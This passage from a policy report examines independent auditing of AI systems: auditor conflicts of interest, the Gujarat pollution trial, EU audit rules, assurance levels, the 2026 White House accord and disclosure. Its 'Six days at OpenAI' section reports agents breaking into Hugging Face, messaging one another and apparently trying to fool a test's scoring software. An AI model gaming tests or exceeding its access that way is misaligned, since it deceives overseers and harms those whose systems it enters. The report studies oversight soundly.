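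Both institutes are also small for the job. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed to approve models. AISI has recruited well despite paying less than industry, but it took two years to test about thirty models, and developers now release new ones every few weeks. Anthropic has promised to assign its own engineers and computing power to government testing. That would ease the shortage, but the testers would rely on the company for staff and equipment as well as the model.

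## Private auditors and who checks them

Private auditors could do some of the testing that would otherwise fall to governments, but the audited company usually chooses the auditor, negotiates what the audit will cover and pays the fee. If the maker of the CV tool can choose between a strict auditor and a lenient one, it has an obvious reason to prefer the lenient one. Strict auditors who lose clients this way have a reason to relax their standards, so audits can get weaker even without bribery.

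The best-known failure of this kind involved Enron, an American energy company. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

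### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for the same factory, so the scheme already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI.

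The researchers divided 473 factories at random. The 240 in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the auditor's position in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same emissions again.
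- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, they wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

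The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Factories presumably expected the regulator, which could close them, to act on a bad report. The four changes took effect together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

A city could copy much of this for hiring software. A second auditor could recalculate New York's impact ratios from the same records. The city could charge each employer a fee, assign the auditors itself and re-check a sample of the audits. This would be harder with frontier developers, because there are few of them and few evaluators able to examine them. A specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in hacking, which leaves little room for random assignment. Gujarat's auditors also had a definite number to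 get right, whereas an audit of a frontier developer often ends in a judgement that a second expert could honestly dispute.

That affects how well re-checks deter false reports. Suppose a lenient report would bring the auditor €50,000 in repeat business, and an overseer re-checks one audit in ten. If a re-check exposes nine false reports out of ten, the auditor has a 9% chance of being caught, and lying is profitable unless the penalty exceeds 50,000 / 0.09, or about €556,000. If the subject is so uncertain that a re-check exposes only one false report in five, the chance falls to 2% and the penalty has to exceed €2.5 million, which few small evaluators could pay. Central payment reduces the incentive to lie by removing the €50,000 gain.

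### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an audit every year by an auditor they choose. The law tries to keep auditors independent by barring them from auditing a company if they have sold it related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, from auditing the same company for more than ten years in a row, and from accepting a fee that depends on the result.

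The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia's operator used Holistic AI, a smaller company that specialises in AI. Auditors gave a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty, and then an overall opinion.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one of 60 duties gets the same result as one that fails 30. Readers have to go through hundreds of pages to learn which duty it failed. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which most interested the public.

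The law requires measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but auditors need more specific criteria to test against. Platforms must give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and the auditors relied on these. An audit can therefore show that a platform carried out its plan to address, say, harm to children without showing that the plan was any good.

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), before the first audit reports appeared, that traditional audit firms might reduce ambitious technical methods to standard procedures, or lose them in chains of subcontractors and tight timetables. The use of company benchmarks is consistent with this forecast. The Commission has not waited for the audits before taking enforcement action. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its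 paid-for blue ticks and its advertising archive, based on an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed.

### Four levels of assurance

Vague criteria would cause the same trouble in audits of frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state exactly how much they checked. Their proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors could choose their own metrics, so a developer could not limit them to the benchmarks it does well on.

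Each audit would carry one of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels. At level one, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. A good report makes obvious faults in that system less likely, but it can't rule out that the company picked flattering evidence or that the danger lies in a model it only uses internally. At level two, the auditor must see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. That should catch honest oversights and crude selection of evidence, though a determined company could still deceive the auditor.

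At levels three and four, the auditor examines the full range of systems, processes and risks, and makes fewer assumptions at each level. Only a level four audit rules out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one for all frontier developers now, and level two soon for the most advanced.

The top two levels are out of reach for now. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to confirm that the model under test is the one in use, that the logs are complete, and that the company has no undisclosed training run elsewhere in its data centres. Developers have no established way to prove to an outsider how all their chips have been used. The auditor would also need enough trusted specialists to cover hardware, security, models and management at once. The paper calls for research and early pilots to close these gaps.

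Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Each conclusion would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one stops being true, for example because the developer has replaced the model. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. For the CV tool, a rule like this would stop the software firm from advertising a March audit after its supplier changed the model in April.

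To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. It also calls for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. But none of its eight main recommendations would end the practice of clients paying their own auditors, which is the part of the old system that the Gujarat trial gives most reason to change.

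The paper relies more on its proposed "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need the government's final approval. The paper models this body on the US accounting board, whose record shows both the need for such a body and its limits. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed, and in 2024 they found this in 39%. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a weak audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, these rates are high for a profession with two decades of oversight, detailed standards, and a subject far better understood than AI.

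### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face shows how far current practice is from the upper levels. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August.

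The seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI included which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

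OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the break-in, so the investigators could not query it. The company said its own researchers could not use it either. This sensible precaution meant the investigators had to rely mainly on records of what the model had already done.

At first the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword search. They pointed out the gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. To check the new set, the investigators took 100 random messages that the models had exchanged and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of a single two-day visit, the report would have relied on a sample selected by the company under investigation.

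Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. Sol had taken part in the attack, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates its share of the activity at roughly 5%. METR found that the copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they lied. An auditor using another company's tool would at least avoid relying on a model that took part in the attack to summarise the evidence.

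OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement helps readers who cannot see a redaction learn whether the auditor thought it mattered.

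METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 for the analysis. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors admit to this kind of influence. The admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an evaluator independent if the company can decline to invite it back.

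OpenAI published its account on the same day. It credits outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with helping validate its findings, and mentions the METR and Redwood inquiry as a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ in emphasis. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, while METR concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Which explanation is right matters for preventing a repeat, and people can debate it because outside investigators read the transcripts.

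OpenAI's account also reveals an organisational failure that the investigators had no mandate to examine. An internal team had noticed models exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. The public has only the company's account of how this happened. By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, the inquiry was probably level one, with better evidence than usual.

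### The White House accord

Five weeks after that report, the largest American developers promised to make outside scrutiny routine. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

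1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

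The design resembles how large companies manage financial risk, and it would have given OpenAI's staff a way to reach the board in May. The text is two pages long and creates no legal duties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing".

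The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and its power to stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see and when the work must end |
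| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict they are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee | Whether the meeting takes place |

The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* uses the words "will aim to" for the board meeting. The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls that the auditor will judge. A good auditor might use that month to criticise the draft standards, but one that helps to write them will later be assessing its own work.

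Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) and argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut.

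Both firms would profit from such rules, as the second argument more or less concedes. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule that only accredited firms may audit developers would shut out competitors, perhaps including non-profits such as METR that know more about how models fail. Desai acknowledges that assurance firms and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither is automatically qualified for everything. The gap in the accord is real, even if the firms pointing it out have an interest in how it is filled. Regulators should be more suspicious of the proposed remedy, and ask whether a qualification tests knowledge of AI models or experience with the paperwork that the applicant already produces.

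### Ties other than the fee

Evaluators have proposed their own conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators who work inside a developer to keep full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with redaction rights as broad as OpenAI's. It also says a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Developers should use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

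Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company says evaluators should not hold shares in the developer they examine. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is a borderline case for auditor independence. In December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture is large enough not to depend on any one partner, but the partnership looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's conditions exclude. An adverse finding about Claude could embarrass the part of Accenture that sells services based on it. Congress acted against much the same conflict after Enron. Aswad (2026),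 in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

Some critics worry that evaluators' beliefs, as well as their business interests, could bias them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported research on AI risk. People in a small field also train together, share funders and change jobs, so an evaluator may be examining former colleagues. A shared outlook could lead an evaluator to exaggerate the dangers of AI or to trust a developer whose staff hold the same views. Paying evaluators centrally would not help with this, but hiring evaluators with different backgrounds and publishing their disagreements probably would. A conclusion that a sceptical accountant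 and a worried biologist both reach is more persuasive than one reached by either alone.

### Compulsory audits and licensed verifiers

Legislators have proposed two ways of going beyond promises. The draft frontier bill that appeared in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would make audits compulsory, but it had not become law by early December. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked on AI at the end of September, with President Trump opposed to new legislation. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

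Some state proposals would leave audits voluntary and reward companies that undergo them. California's SB 813 of 2025 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Under an early version of the bill, certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

A compulsory audit covers developers that would never volunteer, but if they may choose their own auditors, they can look for the most lenient one that satisfies the law. A voluntary scheme attracts careful companies first and may miss the careless ones. If its certificate could save a developer $100 million in court, developers will also pay well for a verifier that seldom refuses one. To counter this, the state would have to re-check verifiers' work, much as the engineers did in Gujarat, and be willing to withdraw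 licences. A state office with a dozen staff would struggle to do either.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a third option, a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea comes from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines them and fines them. The brokers fund it through fees, and a federal agency supervises it.

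A body of this kind would check the developers directly, whereas the accounting board that Brundage and colleagues have in mind checks the auditors. It would solve part of the payment problem, because developers would pay into a common fund and could not take their business elsewhere. But there are thousands of American brokerage firms and only a handful of frontier developers. If three developers supply most of the budget, each could credibly threaten to leave unless a law compelled membership.

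### How accreditation works

Accreditation already provides one check on private auditors in many industries. An accreditation body reviews the audit firm's procedures, examines its staff's qualifications and watches them conduct an audit. It returns periodically and can suspend the firm's accreditation. For AI, the standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what accreditors should expect of firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

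In the EU, each member state has a single national accreditation body, which may not seek profit or compete with those of other member states. An audit firm normally has to apply to the one in its own country, so although it pays for its accreditation, it can't choose a more lenient accreditor. In the United States, several accreditors compete, so they can face the same conflict of interest with audit firms that audit firms face with their clients.

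Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 shows that a firm can check a management system, but gives little indication of whether it could examine a frontier model. Finding out whether a model has a hidden dangerous skill takes different people and equipment. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate programme for auditors of frontier developers, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. For example, an evaluator might qualify to test for biological risks but need a partner to examine the security of the data centre.

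Each speciality would need its own examination, and the people best able to write it work for the developers or for the evaluators who would take it. The accreditor would also need to watch real audits. A software firm that makes a CV tool would only have to admit one more visitor for a day, but at a frontier developer the accreditor's staff would need to see much of what the auditor sees, including confidential transcripts and perhaps the model itself. Under the voluntary accord, the developer can refuse to let them in.

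## What is published and what publication achieves

Even a thorough audit of the CV tool by an accredited auditor could fail to help any applicant if only the software firm reads the findings. But publishing the full report could help a rival copy the tool or show applicants which hidden text raises their score. Most schemes therefore publish only part of the findings.

### Forms of publication

| What is public | Who can use it | Drawback |
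|---|---|---|
| The fact that an audit took place | Journalists, regulators and applicants' lawyers, who then know what to ask for | Buyers may mistake it for a pass |
| The verdict | Buyers choosing between tools | It hides how little the auditor may have checked |
| A summary | Buyers and journalists, who can compare the main figures | The company may have chosen what to leave out |
| The full report | Courts, researchers and other auditors, who can check the reasoning | Rivals can learn how the tool works, and attackers how to fool it |
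| The raw data | Researchers, who can repeat the calculations | Outsiders might identify applicants, and developers can train a tool to pass the same test |

Disclosing that an audit took place is useful even without its findings. A rejected applicant's lawyer who knows about an audit can ask a court to make the firm produce it, though the firm may resist if it commissioned the work through its own lawyers. A public list of audits would also show which firms began one and never announced a result.

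Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of the audit report. The company's board, its senior executives and sometimes its regulator would get the full report. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. The auditor would confirm in writing that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. This is a sensible compromise for frontier developers, whose reports may describe real weaknesses in security. It is harder to justify for the CV tool's impact ratios, which reveal almost nothing a rival could use.

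### Legal limits on regulators

Regulators have less freedom than journalists to publish what they find. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. It exempts cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. An authority could probably announce that the CV tool marks down foreign names, but not publish the instructions that cause it.

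Gauci (2025), a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that companies can claim secrecy with little evidence while regulators must show that they strictly need the information. Gauci would give a company 30 days to justify its claim, after which the regulator could examine the material in a secure setting. The essay also distinguishes telling the public from telling a regulator in confidence, since a trade secret may justify withholding a training method from the public but is a poor reason to withhold it from officials who are bound to keep it confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025, in a data-protection case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a court or supervisory authority, not the company, must weigh the secret against a person's right to an explanation. The Commission's 2026 procedures for general-purpose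 models address part of Gauci's complaint by letting the Commission reject unsupported claims of confidentiality, but they do not cover an independent firm's CV tool.

Companies also have a right to reply. Under EU product law, an authority must give a company at least ten working days to comment before ordering it to correct or withdraw a product, unless the matter is urgent. The company can then point out mistakes, such as a test run on an outdated version. Brundage and colleagues propose including the company's objections in the final record, so readers can see how the auditor answered them.

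Security concerns and unfinished cases can justify delaying publication. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, part of the Act's preamble, lists public and national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings among the interests that authorities must protect. Testers who find a jailbreak can tell the public how serious it is and withhold the exact wording until the developer has fixed the fault. A company named before its case is over may turn out to have done nothing wrong. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises banks and other financial firms, proposed in February 2024 to name more of the firms it was investigating. It dropped the plan in March 2025 after strong objections from the industry, and still names firms under investigation only in exceptional circumstances, apart from a few categories such as suspected unauthorised businesses.

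Defamation law worries private auditors more than regulators. US federal agencies are generally immune from libel suits, and in England a company that sues must show serious financial loss. But a small auditor might not be able to afford to defend even a correct finding. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

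Legislators have already balanced publication against confidentiality and security in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to publish its yearly audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may cut confidential passages and details that would weaken its security, but must send the complete version to the Commission with its reasons for the cuts. The amended AI Act requires publication of the AI Office's own decisions, including the companies' names.

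American law is more protective of manufacturers. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must usually give a manufacturer 15 days' notice before releasing information that identifies it, and must take reasonable steps to ensure the information is accurate and fair. The agency can shorten the notice period if public health and safety require it. In April 2021 it warned households with small children or pets to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after 39 incidents, including a child's death. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but recalled the treadmill 18 days later. A fixed notice period with an exception for urgent danger would suit AI products too, though 15 days is a long time for software that scores thousands of applicants a day.

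### Face-analysis products before and after a public audit

The best-known evidence that naming companies works comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, on photographs of members of parliament from six countries. On 19 December they sent the companies the results in a paper that named none of them, and they published the names 52 days later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

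| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error on all faces, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

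All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months of receiving the results, and their error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group for which they had been highest. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The audit very likely contributed to these changes.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. With only three named companies and no random assignment, the study also cannot separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the private warning before it. Buolamwini worked on both studies and had some interest in showing that the first had mattered, though the figures are easy to check.

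The improvement may also not have spread to other tasks. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Companies apparently fix the fault that an audit publicises, which is a good reason to choose the published measure carefully.

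### Restaurant grades and transparency scores

A later study found that restaurant hygiene grades had no effect on illness, although they had long seemed to offer stronger evidence because researchers could measure illness as well as inspection scores. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. When Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, the effect disappeared. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

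Higher restaurant inspection scores don't reliably show that fewer people are getting ill, because an inspector can avoid an argument by raising an 89 to a 90, the lowest score that earns an A. An AI auditor whose client needs an impact ratio of 0.8 would be similarly tempted to raise a 0.79.

The longest series of public scores for AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities grade how much companies disclose about their models. The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which partly explains the fall. Still, most companies were not open about their models after two years of public ranking.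 The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

The face-analysis audit probably had more effect because it gave each company one easily understood error rate on the same test, and customers could switch to a competitor. The companies could also reduce the error quickly, partly by training on more varied photographs. An employer that posts its own hiring audit on a careers page, as New York's law requires, faces much less of this pressure.

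### Reports that reassure without informing

A published figure can be true and still mislead. After the face-analysis audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, so a customer who used all the answers would have seen a much higher error rate.

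A firm can mislead people by choosing which audits to publish, even when each audit is done honestly. Suppose a biased CV tool has a 20% chance of passing an audit by luck. If the software firm commissions five independent audits and publishes only the best, the chance that at least one is a pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Registering each audit and its pass mark beforehand would reveal that the other four took place. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance for a related reason, to stop auditors from adjusting their questions after seeing the answers.

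Readers cannot safely assume the worst of every company that stays silent. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) studied restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, which could choose whether the county posted their hygiene grades online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to post it than those that had barely earned it.

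A usable report therefore has to let outside readers judge how far to trust the auditor's conclusion. For the CV tool, the difference might look like this.

| Item | Wording that reassures | Wording that informs |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We audited the hiring platform." | "We tested version 4.2 on English CVs for shop jobs. We did not test the PDF converter." |
| Access | "The company cooperated fully." | "We had 5,000 queries and no training data. The company refused our request for its earlier test results." |
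| Method | "We applied leading techniques." | "We submitted 2,500 pairs of CVs that differed only in the name, and set the pass mark beforehand." |
| Uncertainty | "We found no major bias." | "Foreign names lowered the score by 4 points on average (95% interval: 3 to 5)." |
| Expiry | The date of the report | "This conclusion lapses on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the firm changes the model, its instructions or the cut-off." |
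| Payment | Nothing | "The software firm paid us €60,000, which is 8% of our annual income. The fee did not depend on the result." |

The share of an auditor's income that comes from one client is a measure of how much the auditor depends on that client. Rules in other fields often treat 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees as a warning level, but Brundage and colleagues note that such limits could be hard to meet because there are so few frontier developers. They also want auditors to explain the reasoning behind each conclusion, state any reservations and recommend fixes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of just noting the gap. They suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings, since signatures have improved the quality of financial audits.

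### The unpublished American framework

Governments also withhold information about testing. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. On 1 September the group sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also called for the framework to be published (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

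The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director had written on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what they were:

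- **The framework:** seven pages dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice.
- **A draft executive order:** seven pages from May, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority. It cited the exemption for deliberations and legal advice again.
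- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records, 46 pages in all, naming the "trusted partners" allowed to use a model before its release. Besides national security and the 2015 law, the government cited commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn the names from companies' customer lists.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A foreign intelligence service could learn something from the exact hacking skills that trigger a review, and a list of early users would show it whom to attack. But publishing a deadline for the government's decision, or a procedure for challenging it, seems unlikely to endanger anyone. The act requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the office maintained that it could separate nothing. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

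Secrecy also favours the companies that already know the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that have read the framework are large, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A smaller developer may not know whether its next model is covered, or how long a review would delay its launch. An outside auditor also cannot check a developer's claim to have followed the framework without a copy of it.

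## How jurisdictions divide the work

The White House can keep its review framework secret partly because no law requires it to publish the criteria for judging a model. Other governments divide the work of checking AI differently. The work includes setting standards, collecting data, testing systems, publishing findings and punishing companies that fail. None of the six jurisdictions below gives all five tasks to one body.

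| Jurisdiction | Sets standards | Collects data | Tests | Publishes | Punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Private standards bodies, at the Commission's request | AI Office for models and some systems; national authorities for the rest | Providers; notified bodies for some systems; AI Office for models | Commission (database of high-risk systems); AI Office (its decisions) | AI Office and national authorities |
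| UK | Existing regulators, each in its own field | The same regulators | AISI, by agreement; private firms, if a company hires them | AISI; regulators, if they choose | Existing regulators, under existing laws |
| US | NIST (voluntary); state and city lawmakers | State offices; the FTC when it investigates | CAISI, by agreement; auditors that companies hire | Developers and employers, where a state or city requires it | State attorneys general, city agencies and the FTC |
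| China | National standards committee and ministries | Cyberspace Administration of China | The provider or a firm it hires, before officials review the results | Cyberspace Administration (list of approved services) | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |
| Singapore | A government agency and its non-profit foundation (voluntary) | The foundation, from companies that join its pilots | Specialist firms, working with deployers | The foundation; companies, if they choose | Nobody for skipping a test; existing regulators for breaking other laws |
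| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | The ministry | Companies, which may hire a certifier | Companies | The ministry, once a grace period ends |

### The European Union's two levels

A general-purpose model is the same product in every EU country, and few officials anywhere know how to examine one. The EU therefore assigns these models to the AI Office, so that 27 countries do not each have to build a team. National authorities oversee products like the CV tool, which depend more on local conditions. A Spanish official, for example, can read Spanish CVs and probably knows how Spanish shops recruit.

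With so many national authorities, one country could ban a tool that its neighbour considers harmless. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the procedure for settling such differences. Suppose that in 2028 the Spanish authority finds that the CV tool breaks the Act by marking down foreign names. It must order the software firm to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days, and the firm must correct it everywhere in the EU. If the firm does too little, Spain restricts the tool at home and notifies the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the Spanish measure is legally considered justified, and the other countries must restrict the tool too. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. For banned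 practices, the deadline for objections is 30 days and the deadline for the Commission's decision is 60 days.

One capable authority can therefore protect applicants across the EU, and the software firm gains little by basing itself in the country with the weakest regulator. But an objection could keep the tool on sale outside Spain for six months, during which a chain the size of the supermarket would screen another twenty thousand applications.

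National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, also have a role. If an equality body suspects that the CV tool discriminates, it can get the documents it needs through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the software firm if necessary. If the documents don't show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test. This involves people who understand discrimination law, but they depend on the authority to pass on the evidence.

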